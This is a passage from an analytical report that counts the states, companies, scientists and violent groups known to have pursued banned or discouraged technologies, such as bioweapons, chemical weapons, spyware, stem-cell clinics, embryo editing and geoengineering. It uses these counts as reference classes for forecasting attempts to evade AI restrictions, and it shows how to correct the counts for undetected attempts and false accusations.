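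The Soviet Union then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that used civilian drug and vaccine research as cover, alongside the existing military laboratories. At its peak the programme employed 65,000 people at dozens of sites, compared with about 3,400 in the American programme during the Cold War. Engineers developed bombs and spray systems for medium-range bombers, and they may have been working on cruise missiles in the late 1980s. Former officials have said that many participants assumed the Americans were also violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

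In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but some prominent Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

Testimony from insiders settled the matter. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the network. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Later that year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States and gave a much fuller account. In 1994 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed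 that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

The Soviet Union broke the convention for about fourteen years before a defector gave the West an inside account, and for about seventeen before Moscow admitted it. Western experts never gained access to the main military laboratories. In a count of pursuers, the Soviet Union is one entry, weighted the same as Rhodesia.

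### Current accusations

In its 2024 report on arms control compliance, the US State Department concluded that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it raised concerns about China and Iran. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists those four plus Egypt, Israel and Syria as still under suspicion. The number of current programmes is therefore two or seven, depending on whether suspected ones are counted.

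These assessments come from one government, which rarely publishes its evidence. Russia denies having a programme. The 2014 report, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, said Egypt had "continued to improve its biotechnology infrastructure". The same is true of many countries with no interest in weapons. Briefing slides from the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), part of the US National Defense University, say that no public reporting shows any country with a large biological programme, but acknowledge that the United States cannot confirm that past programmes have ended.

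American intelligence assessments have also changed over time. In their report for the first half of 2000, the intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran "already has manufactured and stockpiled several thousand tons of chemical weapons". They wrote that Iran had "likely" stockpiled them in their report for the first half of 2003, and that it "may" have in their report for the second half. From 2004 their reports no longer mentioned a stockpile. Datasets compiled in 2001 and 2005 could therefore have classified Iran differently even if both used these reports. Poor Toulabi judges that Iran had chemical weapons from 1987 to 1991.

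### Chemical weapons

The evidence is better for chemical weapons, because the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under international inspection. Eight states have declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. Horowitz and Narang's list and Poor Toulabi's both omit Albania, although both are based on careful searches through decades of accusations. Albania had a small stock from abroad, which its government declared only in 2003.

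Declarations cover only what a state still held when it joined, so they leave out countries that had already disarmed, such as Britain and South Africa. Horowitz and Narang count 33 states that pursued chemical weapons and 31 that possessed them, for a total of 49 different states. Poor Toulabi dismisses 21 of these. Seven more fall outside the recount because their last recorded year is 1945, which leaves 21.

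Some of the rejected entries had very little evidence behind them. Horowitz and Narang record Afghanistan as pursuing chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994, but one of their sources described an Afghan government chemical weapons capability as highly unlikely and reported only that the government may have let Soviet forces use their own chemical weapons. The recount also corrects dates. Horowitz and Narang list Iraq as possessing chemical weapons until 2000, but the American team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991.

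Official statements from 1989 give a rough idea of how many states could have made chemical weapons. The director of the US arms control agency told the Senate that around 20 states had a large enough chemical industry to produce a militarily significant quantity, and that five or six had stockpiled that much. Later that year a State Department official said that 22 nations had chemical weapons ready for use, then described the same 22 to reporters as states that had them or might be able to. By Poor Toulabi's dates, about fourteen states had chemical weapons at the time. If all fourteen were among the 20 that could produce them in quantity, which is doubtful for the smaller states, 70% of capable states had chemical weapons. Counting only large stockpiles, the share was 25–30%.

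All the chemical programmes in the recount had begun by the end of the 1980s, some years before the convention opened for signature in 1993. The treaty therefore can't explain why states stopped launching new programmes, although negotiations were already under way. It did more to end existing ones. Poor Toulabi dates the end of the Chinese, Indian, South Korean and US programmes to 1997.

The Arms Control Association counts 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed without ratifying. Poor Toulabi's data show that Israel and North Korea still possessed chemical weapons in 2010 and that Egypt was still pursuing them. Among members, Syria is the clearest case of an incomplete declaration. It joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later attributed further chemical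 attacks to its air force. Western governments accuse Russia of keeping an undeclared programme, citing the nerve agent poisonings of Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020.

The US State Department's 2024 findings list Russia, Syria, Iran and Myanmar as in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Myanmar is accused of never declaring a programme from the 1980s, so a finding of non-compliance is not always evidence that a state is pursuing weapons now.

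### Do states treat one weapon as a substitute for another?

In the 1980s American officials often called chemical and biological weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb". If the phrase is accurate, restricting one type of weapon pushes states towards another, and a state that gets an atomic bomb should lose interest in chemical and biological weapons.

Horowitz and Narang found that states pursuing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons tended to pursue the other types too. Other things being equal, a state pursuing nuclear weapons was about five times as likely as others to begin pursuing chemical ones, and a state pursuing chemical weapons was about thirteen times as likely to begin a nuclear programme. Once states acquired nuclear weapons, they became less interested in the other two types, and some gave them up. The estimated chance of a state with nuclear weapons starting a chemical programme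 was practically zero.

Poor Toulabi argues that the last result is an artefact. In Horowitz and Narang's data, every nuclear-armed state already had chemical weapons when it got the bomb, so none of them could start a chemical programme, and many kept their chemical weapons for years afterwards. When Poor Toulabi reran the analysis with the new dataset, that result disappeared. The fivefold effect of nuclear pursuit on chemical pursuit fell to about threefold and was no longer statistically significant, but states pursuing chemical weapons were still nearly four times as likely to start a nuclear programme.

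The objection about nuclear-armed states is convincing. The rest of the rerun shows less than Poor Toulabi claims, because a statistically insignificant threefold effect is compatible with both no effect and a large one. Only six countries in Horowitz and Narang's data ever pursued nuclear and chemical weapons at the same time. Individual cases offer some support for substitution. Iraqi officials described their biological programme as a stopgap while the slower nuclear programme continued, and the United States gave up biological weapons partly because it thought its nuclear arsenal was enough of a deterrent.

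All eleven states in Poor Toulabi's biological count also appear in the chemical one. Thirteen of the 21 chemical states (62%) are also among Jo and Gartzke's 21 nuclear pursuers, compared with about 5% of all other countries. Part of this overlap must reflect industry and dangerous neighbours, which make every kind of weapon more feasible or more attractive.

The lists of states that sought nuclear, chemical and biological weapons overlap, with only 29 different states across all three. The lists are therefore not independent samples of how states respond to restrictions. A state that was unusually keen to acquire forbidden weapons may have raised all three base rates.

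### Spyware

Commercial spyware is software that private companies sell to governments to secretly read a target's phone. Exporting countries restrict who may buy it. Israel's defence ministry, for example, licenses foreign sales. In November 2021 the United States put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, on a trade blacklist. A government can usually buy the software legally, but the way it uses the software may break its own laws or human rights law.

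The Carnegie Endowment's inventory of spyware contracts, which Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot analysed in 2023, shows that at least 74 governments bought spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. Forty-four were autocracies and 30 were democracies. The forensics tools copy data from phones that the police have already seized, so the number that bought spyware itself is probably somewhat lower. But the inventory also misses any contracts that journalists, researchers or leaks have not exposed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which also has intelligence sources, said in April 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought commercial intrusion software over the previous decade.

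Almost any government can afford these products, so all 193 members of the United Nations are a reasonable denominator, though they would not be for nuclear weapons. On that basis, Carnegie's figure is 38% of governments in twelve years, or about 4% of the remaining governments becoming buyers each year. That is about twenty times the rate at which states started biological programmes before 1986. These figures exclude states that write their own spyware and don't need to buy it.

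Governments could buy spyware as a finished product for ordinary police and intelligence work, with little fear of punishment. Its low cost alone can't explain the gap, since many states could also afford a small biological programme. The spyware count also partly reflects which sales the Israeli government was willing to license, because 56 of Carnegie's 74 governments bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. A stricter licensing policy might have produced a much smaller count from the same demand.

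The table divides the weapons counts by Horowitz and Narang's 187 countries, so the shares are of all states, not only capable ones.

| Class and source | Pursuers | Denominator | Share | Period | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, Carus | 23 | 187 | 12% | 1915–2015 | Graded, but the total includes "possible" cases |
| Biological, Horowitz and Narang | 21 | 187 | 11% | 1945–2000 | Ungraded; several entries rest on allegations |
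| Biological, Poor Toulabi | 11 | 187 | 6% | 1946–2010 | Strict; likely to miss well-hidden programmes |
| Chemical, Horowitz and Narang | 49 | 187 | 26% | 1945–2000 | Ungraded; many entries rest on allegations |
| Chemical, Poor Toulabi | 21 | 187 | 11% | 1946–2010 | Strict; misses Albania |
| Chemical, declared stockpiles | 8 | 193 treaty members | 4% | Since 1997 | Owners' declarations, checked by inspectors; omits earlier disarmers |
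| Spyware or phone forensics, Carnegie Endowment | At least 74 | 193 UN members | 38% | 2011–2023 | Exposed contracts; purchases mostly lawful |
| Spyware, UK National Cyber Security Centre | More than 80 | 193 UN members | Over 41% | About 2013–2023 | One government's assessment; no list of buyers |

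## How many companies, scientists and violent groups pursue banned or discouraged technologies?

The most capable AI systems come mostly from companies, so a reference class made only of states leaves out the actors that an AI restriction would bind most directly. Companies also behave differently from states. The number of states hardly changes from one decade to the next, whereas founders can start a company, raise money and close it within a year. Companies need customers or investors, and they can move to a country with looser rules. The risk of losing an ally's protection kept some governments from seeking nuclear weapons. Start-up founders have little reason to worry about that, but the risk of prison may deter them strongly.

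The state counts also leave out scientists and violent groups, some of whom could use a restricted AI model if its weights leaked. Each has its own record of pursuing things that governments ban or colleagues condemn.

### Violent groups and epidemic weapons

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimated how much AI could raise the risk of one kind of attack. In it, a single person or a group of up to five, with no state or terrorist organisation directing them, releases a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities:

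Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the money to try, L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also do it in real conditions without being stopped. The product of these three is C, the number of capable actors. R is the attempt share for a single year, where an attempt means at least a month of effort. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

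Nobody has ever carried out such an attack, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate R directly. Righetti used past plots, interviews with specialists, records of other rare behaviour, and a survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). For each quantity, he compared several rough estimates, judged which were too high or too low, and picked a figure among them.

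The lowest usable estimate of R came from known plots. Rose Hadshar reviewed past cases and found about two in which someone with a science degree might have chosen an epidemic pathogen if one had been available. Righetti treated this as two attempts in thirty years, or 0.01 per million people a year. He then looked at attempts by Americans to assassinate their president. There have been about 32 in 400 million person-years, which is close to 0.1 per million people a year. He thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than these attempts, but also that the records miss many attempts, so he assumed the two errors cancel out and kept 0.1.

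The survey answers were much higher, from 1 to 100 per million a year for people with doctorates in laboratory biology. Righetti treated these as a ceiling, because some were so high that he suspected respondents had misread the question. He settled on 0.3 per million for these biologists and 0.03 per million for science graduates, each uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

If he had used even the bottom of the survey range for the biologists, 1 per million, their contribution to the risk would have more than tripled. He may be right to distrust the survey, but he also reports that some specialists think the public record is badly incomplete. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, but some of his interviewees estimate that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

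With these figures, the model gives about 89,000 capable people worldwide, a 1% annual chance that one of them tries to cause an epidemic, and a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic. The implied attempt share is roughly 0.1 per million capable people a year, more than ten thousand times lower than the rate at which states started biological programmes before 1986. Part of the gap exists because Righetti counts only attempts to cause an epidemic, but a forecaster still can't apply the attempt share for states to individuals.

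If the same rates held for all 220 million people in the model, regardless of ability, between two and three people would try each year, nearly all with no realistic chance of success. Using data on earlier plots and the survey, Righetti estimates that 32% of those who put in a month would continue for three months and 8% for a year. A forecaster who defines pursuit as a year's work would therefore count about a twelfth as many attempts as one who defines it as a month's work.

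### What AI changes in the model

Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI systems pass two tests. In the first, AI help adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, AI help lets them write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. The table shows what he changed, before any safeguards.

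| Group | People with enough money | Could make the virus: now, then with AI | Would try, per million a year: now, then with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, then 40% | 0.3, then 0.3 |
| Other science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, then 11% | 0.03, then 0.06 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% or less, then 1% | 0.01, then 0.02 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The risk grows less than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable are graduates and others, who are much less likely than the biologists to try. In a further scenario in which AI or other tools also help find more dangerous viruses, the yearly chance reaches 1.3% and expected deaths reach about 52,000 a year.

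Righetti doubled R for everyone but the biologists, reasoning that more people will attempt something if they expect it to work. No data on attempts support the factor of two. Multiplying his central figures without it gives an epidemic risk of about 0.7% a year, so most of the increase comes from the larger number of capable people and would remain if the doubling were wrong. A fiftyfold rise in R, for instance after one widely reported attack inspired others, would have a larger effect than anything else in the model.

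Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median rose from 0.1% a year to 0.6%. They had seen Righetti's reasoning, so their estimates are weaker support than eleven independent ones would be.

### Plots on record

The START consortium at the University of Maryland, which studies terrorism, keeps a much broader count. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025) describes 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which violent non-state actors plotted with, tried to get or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. About 77% of the events involved chemicals and 22% a biological agent, while 3% were attempts to acquire nuclear materials. Half of the biological events involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. Applying a strict definition of the capability to a record like this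 leaves Righetti's two cases, so a forecaster who counted all 593 events as attempts at a mass-casualty weapon would overestimate the number of such attempts by a factor of hundreds.

The database also counts events, and one group can cause many. Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998. Outside 1998, the three largest surges of attacks each came mainly from one organisation: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. A companion database lists 541 individuals since 1932, including ordinary criminals. Of these, 35% operated in the United States, which Binder thinks is mostly because American courts publish more.

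The average over all 35 years is 17 events a year, but no year since 2017 has had more than ten. A base rate from the whole period would therefore overstate the recent rate, unless recent plots are taking longer to come to light. Some plotters also switch to conventional weapons, which are easier to get. Of 32 plots that Binder records as abandoned, 12 led to a later plot with conventional weapons.

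### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons before its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Philipp Bleek calls the cult's biological weapons programme the most extensive non-state one yet discovered. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, he counts only one other known non-state effort to make and spread an aerosol weapon or anthrax: the letters posted to American media and politicians in 2001.

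Aum Shinrikyo failed repeatedly with biological agents even though it had ample money. Righetti cites inflation-adjusted figures that put the cult's worth at between $0.5 billion and $2 billion and its spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million. It kept trying with biological agents, then turned to sarin. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) traces the technical difficulties with the help of insiders. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* also blames the cult's leadership, describing fantastical thinking, ideological limits on what members could do, and capricious decisions.

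Aum is one pursuer, so it adds almost nothing to an estimate of how many groups would try. It is more useful as a warning about p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, because a rich group that could hire scientists and work for years still failed at the harder weapon. Aum also shows that a group can keep trying after it fails, which doesn't fit Righetti's picture of people who mostly give up within months. His curve describes individuals and tiny cells, whereas an organisation can replace members who lose interest.

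### Stem-cell clinics

Hundreds of American businesses sell stem cell injections for pain, sports injuries, lung disease and many other conditions. Most such products need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can be sold, and these businesses don't have it. The law exempts some procedures, for example when a doctor returns a patient's own cells, barely processed, to do the same job in the body, so some sellers may be within the law.

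Leigh Turner, a public health researcher, has twice counted US businesses selling stem cell treatments by searching for their advertising. He and the biologist Paul Knoepfler found 351 businesses with 570 clinics in 2016. *The American stem cell sell in 2021* (Turner 2021) reports 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics as of 31 March 2021. Taken at face value, the number of businesses grew by about a third every year. Turner had better search methods the second time, so the true growth was slower, but he also found many announcements of new clinics and of existing practices adding stem cells to their services.

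A practice that already has patients and treatment rooms can start offering stem-cell treatments at little cost. Fewer than a quarter of the businesses presented themselves as stem-cell specialists. The others included pain clinics, podiatrists, chiropractors, spas and dentists. Only 56 published a price, with a median of $4,000, which patients usually paid themselves.

The FDA deliberately limited enforcement. From November 2017 it gave sellers time to find out whether they needed approval, and it extended this grace period to May 2021 because of the pandemic, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Unproven stem cell treatment industry in the USA*. During those years the agency won a permanent injunction against one company and sought another against a network of clinics. It also sent 38 formal letters alleging violations and milder letters to about 400 other businesses. Few sellers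 used the time to comply, and Turner suspects that many new ones started because they expected no punishment.

The timing only partly supports him. The trade was nearly two decades old by 2021, and 351 businesses had joined it before the grace period began. Congress also passed laws in 2016 and 2018 to widen access to experimental treatments, which may have encouraged sellers. When the grace period ended, most of the businesses kept operating and new ones kept opening, so the mere possibility of stricter enforcement did little to deter sellers.

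Turner's surveys count sellers but not the practices that could have become sellers, so they don't provide an attempt share. For instance, the 1,480 sellers would be 3% of the practices that could have offered the injections if there were 50,000 such practices, and 15% if there were 10,000.

### Heritable genome editing

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese government guidelines already forbade using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but no criminal law specifically covered it. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and convicted two colleagues. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

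Years later, three start-ups in the United States, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, took up the idea. In 2025 they hoped to develop embryo editing and possibly use it in pregnancies, according to Undark (2026). Several founders spoke of preventing serious disease, while Bootstrap Bio's chief executive wanted to "expand people's conception of what biotech is actually good for", according to a podcast quoted by NPR (2025). As of November 2025, neither Manhattan Genomics nor Preventive had disclosed which diseases it would target or which techniques it would use, according to *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025).

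Private companies in most American states may legally edit embryos in a dish. But since 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so nobody can get permission for a trial. No company has yet tested how strictly the government would enforce this. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025 and Manhattan Genomics in March 2026. A WIRED report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the two closures to money problems and internal conflict. By April 2026, one scientist's team was known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and three companies were known to have taken steps towards doing so, of which one remained.

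Only He's team clearly meets the definition of pursuit, because it set out to produce children and did. The companies had staff, advisers or investors, but lab research that doesn't lead to a pregnancy is lawful, and a founder who would wait for Congress to lift the restriction is not trying to get around it. The count is therefore one or four, depending on how much weight a forecaster gives to stated ambitions.

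### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, usually by spreading particles high in the atmosphere. Until recently, universities and public institutions did most of the research. DW counts two commercial start-ups that have appeared within three years, Make Sunsets and Stardust Solutions.

Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" and releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide. It started in Mexico but left after the government announced that it would ban such releases. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, the company moved its launches to Nevada and California. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about the launches, and the company replied that it had released about 0.1 tons in total. It was still launching balloons in February 2026.

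A tenth of a ton of sulfur dioxide has no measurable effect on the climate. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the world for about two years, put roughly 15 million tons into the stratosphere. Make Sunsets therefore resembles the states that had a crude biological weapon but could not kill on a large scale.

Stardust, an Israeli-American company formed in 2023, aims for planet-scale geoengineering and is developing its own reflective particle. It raised $60 million in October 2025. Meyer (2025) reported in *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* that its chief executive said it would not deploy the technology until governments authorised it. If Stardust keeps to that, no known company is pursuing planet-scale geoengineering in defiance of anyone.

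Anyone pursuing solar geoengineering also has few bans to defy. No treaty prohibits it, according to The Independent, although Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have passed bans. Lawmakers in 37 states had proposed bans by July 2026, according to SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US*. WAMC's *A solar geoengineering company* (2026) reports that more than 600 scientists and academics have called for an international ban.

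### Why are some of these populations so much larger?

| Population | Known pursuers | What was illegal | Enforcement | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem-cell sellers | 351 businesses in 2016; 1,480 in 2021 | Selling most of these products in the US without FDA approval | One injunction, 38 formal letters, about 400 milder ones | Patients, at a median price of $4,000 |
| Heritable genome editing | One team in 2018; three start-ups in 2025–26, two now closed | Pregnancies with edited embryos, under Chinese guidelines (later criminal law) and, in effect, in the US | Prison in China; untested in the US | None that a company may lawfully serve in either country |
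| Solar geoengineering | Two start-ups by late 2025 | Releases in three US states; Mexico announced a ban | One federal demand for information | A few buyers of credits; no government yet |

The large population had paying customers, weak enforcement and cheap entry, while each of the two small ones lacked at least one of these. Comparing the cases supports some of these factors more strongly than others as explanations for the difference in size.

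Low cost and weak enforcement can't be enough by themselves to attract many companies. Anyone with a van and some balloons could copy Make Sunsets, and outside three states the risk of punishment is slight, yet it is the only company known to launch such balloons. The obvious difference from the clinics is demand. A patient in pain will pay thousands of dollars for a promised cure, but someone who buys a cooling credit gets no private benefit. Profit, the explanation that holds up best, also fits the closures of the embryo-editing start-ups, which had nothing they could lawfully sell and ran short of money.

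Professional censure looks weaker. Scientists have condemned the stem-cell clinics for years, but the clinics have multiplied. Censure may work only on people who need the profession's goodwill. A chiropractor who injects stem cells can ignore stem-cell researchers, but a company that wants to edit embryos has to recruit embryologists and fertility doctors. Even so, Manhattan Genomics had attracted a prominent fertility doctor and a pioneer of another controversial fertility technique as advisers before it closed.

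A shortage of skilled people seems to reduce successes more than attempts. Binder finds that violent actors generally lack chemical or biological training, yet hundreds of them tried. A shortage may limit attempts more among companies, since investors are unlikely to fund a founder who obviously can't do the work. It isn't clear that embryo editing has a shortage, though. Thousands of laboratories can edit genes, many clinics can create embryos, and He Jiankui needed only a small team to combine the two.

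Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, because there are more possible causes than cases. For example, the large number of sellers may cause weak enforcement, rather than result from it, because a regulator can pursue five companies much more easily than 1,480. The counts also come from different methods. Turner searched systematically for businesses that advertise, while the totals for the other two populations come mostly from news reports, which would miss a clinic that quietly edited embryos for a few rich clients.

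The fields also differ in age. Stem-cell selling began as what Turner calls a trickle and took nearly two decades to reach 1,480 businesses. The first children from edited embryos were born in 2018, and commercial geoengineering is only a few years old. These two newer fields may never attract more than two or three companies, or they may grow as the stem-cell trade did.

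## How many attempts go unseen?

Every historical count includes only attempts that somebody found out about. The counts in the previous section would miss a clinic that secretly edited embryos, and those in earlier sections would miss a government that successfully hid a weapons laboratory. To estimate how many attempts took place, a forecaster needs to correct for both undetected attempts and false accusations.

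### Dividing by the chance of detection

n = N × d

The true number of attempts is N = n/d, where n is the number of known attempts and d is the probability that a real attempt becomes known to outside observers by a given date. Ten known attempts imply about 11 in total if d is 0.9, and about 33 if d is 0.3.

Those are averages, and luck matters more when detection is poor. With d at 0.9, the true number will typically be within one or two of 11, but with d at 0.3 it could easily be 24 or 42, even if the forecaster knows d exactly. The formula is also no help when there are no known attempts, because it gives zero for any value of d. The forecaster then has to estimate how many attempts could have stayed hidden. Three attempts that each had a 30% chance of detection would all escape notice about a third of the time.

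The number of capable actors limits how low d can be, because the number that tried can't exceed it. Bleek counted 17 states that pursued nuclear weapons. If only Meyer's 34 states with the industry and uranium were capable, d was at least 50%. With Stoll's looser total of about 48, it was at least 35%.

Nobody has measured d for secret weapons programmes. Allison and Herzog's model in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) starts the world's ability to detect a nuclear programme at 50 and a state's ability to hide one at 20, but these are scores on an abstract scale, not percentages. They also point out that detection has improved in bursts, usually after a failure. For example, the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991 led to broader inspection rights. A d estimated from the 1980s is therefore probably too low for the 2000s. Better detection may also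 reduce N by deterring some actors from trying. There is no record for covert AI projects, and the 28 verification methods catalogued in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) are still only candidates.

For nuclear programmes, a d of about 0.8 seems a reasonable judgement, because most of the known ones involved hundreds of people and began more than forty years ago. That value would raise Bleek's count of pursuers from 17 to about 21, and their share of Stoll's capable states from 35% to 44%.

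### False accusations

Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It still belonged on a list of states that had ever sought such weapons, but not on a list of states that had them in 2003.

If a list contains accusations, the formula needs another term:

N = a × t/d

Here a is the number of actors accused and t is the fraction of accusations that are true. Carus accepted 23 of his 44 suspected biological-weapons states as at least possible cases, so t is about 52%. If 70% of real programmes have come to light (d = 0.7), the true number is 44 × 0.52/0.7, or about 33. The list of 44 would then overstate the true number, even though it misses some programmes. The two numbers would match only if t equalled d.

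Bleek and Poor Toulabi had already excluded the accusations they found weak, so multiplying their totals by 52% would correct for false accusations twice.

Alex Bollfrass compared how well American, British and German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reported in 2018, on the politics website Good Authority, that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time. Since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, with the overestimate of Iraq in 2003 a major exception. His 90% can't serve as d, because it covers judgements about how far a programme had got as well as whether one existed, and he could check those judgements only against programmes that eventually came to light. But because underestimates were more common, nuclear counts are more likely to need correcting upwards than downwards. By contrast, 21 of the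 44 states on Carus's biological list, or about 48%, had never had a programme. Biological accusations are probably less reliable because a vaccine plant looks much the same whether or not it has a military purpose.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for decades, so its record should be some guide to d. Baker (2023) reviewed that record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Under the standard agreements, which came into use in the early 1970s, states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check that none of it is missing. No state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a site under these safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb instead built secret facilities, which the agreements were not designed to find.

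Seven members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty pursued nuclear weapons although the treaty barred them from having any. Inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, research in Yugoslavia, and purchases by South Korea. They caught only North Korea's violation themselves, when their first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. This one-in-seven detection rate is poor, but it applies only to inspectors working under the standard agreements. Outside observers as a whole did much better, since all seven cases are now known through spies, wars, opposition groups and confessions.

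In the late 1990s the IAEA began to add a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared activity. Baker found that the protocol had no known major failures but had almost never been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while the protocol was in operation, and inspectors discovered that it had handled nuclear material in secret. Even a system that catches only half of all violators has a 50% chance of a perfect record after one attempt. Inspectors also have trouble ruling out secret work. For 2021 the IAEA said it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force had any undeclared activity.

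Baker reports that although the older safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities, the weapons programmes behind them "were all discovered or abandoned" before they produced a weapon. The review could not include programmes that are still secret, so its finding would be the same even if ten others had never been found.

The claim is partly testable, because it would be false if a state under safeguards had secretly built a bomb and later tested or announced it. Baker acknowledges that the public would not know about well-kept secrets but gives two reasons to think there are few. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which require other countries to know about them, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Of the ten states widely thought to have built weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it.

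Deterrence and prestige give states a reason to reveal a finished arsenal. A government that spent five years and a great deal of money on a bomb and then gave up has no such reason, and it may also fear sanctions for having broken its word. This supports a high d for acquisition but a lower d for pursuit, which is what N counts.

The same problem affects the record of national intelligence agencies. According to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), American intelligence learned of foreign nuclear weapons efforts relatively early "in every known case". This is good evidence of how quickly the agencies detected the programmes they found, but it provides no evidence about the share they missed.

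### Why recent counts are too low

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear facility at Natanz. Jo and Gartzke date the start of Iran's nuclear programme to 1984, eighteen years earlier, although some evidence of secret enrichment became public from 1995 onward. The Soviet biological weapons programme violated the international ban for about fourteen years before a defector described it. An analyst counting active programmes from public sources in 1988 would probably have missed Iran and could only have suspected the Soviet Union.

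The delay before an attempt is counted depends on who is counting. Jo and Gartzke date the start of South Africa's nuclear programme to 1971. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that a satellite had found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. President de Klerk did not announce until March 1993 that South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them. American officials therefore had strong evidence after six years, while a scholar who waited for confirmation would have counted the programme only after 22.

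Because of such delays, a steady rate of attempts will always look as if it has recently fallen sharply. Forecasters can correct for this by grouping attempts by when they began and dividing the known number in each group by the chance that an attempt of that age has become known by now. All the figures in this table are invented.

| When the attempts began | Known today | Chance that one has surfaced by now | Corrected number |
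|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 years ago | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| 11–15 years ago | 6 | 60% | 10 |
| 6–10 years ago | 4 | 40% | 10 |
| In the last 5 years | 1 | 10% | 10 |

The number of known attempts falls from eight to one even though the true number stays the same. The estimate in the bottom row is also nearly useless because one more discovery would raise it from 10 to 20. A forecaster can often do better by ignoring the last few years and using the rate from older periods, if nothing important has changed since.

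The percentages in the third column have to come from past delays in discovery. Averaging the delays of all known cases makes discovery look faster than it is, because a known attempt that began ten years ago must have been discovered within ten years, while slower discoveries from the same year are still to come. It is safer to use only attempts that began several decades ago, since most of them have had time to surface, though this still leaves out any that will never be discovered.

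The nuclear data show no new programmes between 1985 and 2002, when the earlier rate implied about fifteen. Delayed detection could explain some of this fall, but most of it is probably real. The only plausible addition since then is Syria's. If all fifteen programmes had started and each had just a 30% chance of having surfaced by now, the chance that no more than one would be known is about 3.5%. Secrecy could account for the whole fall only if detection were much worse than the older record suggests.

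### Estimating the hidden cases from two lists

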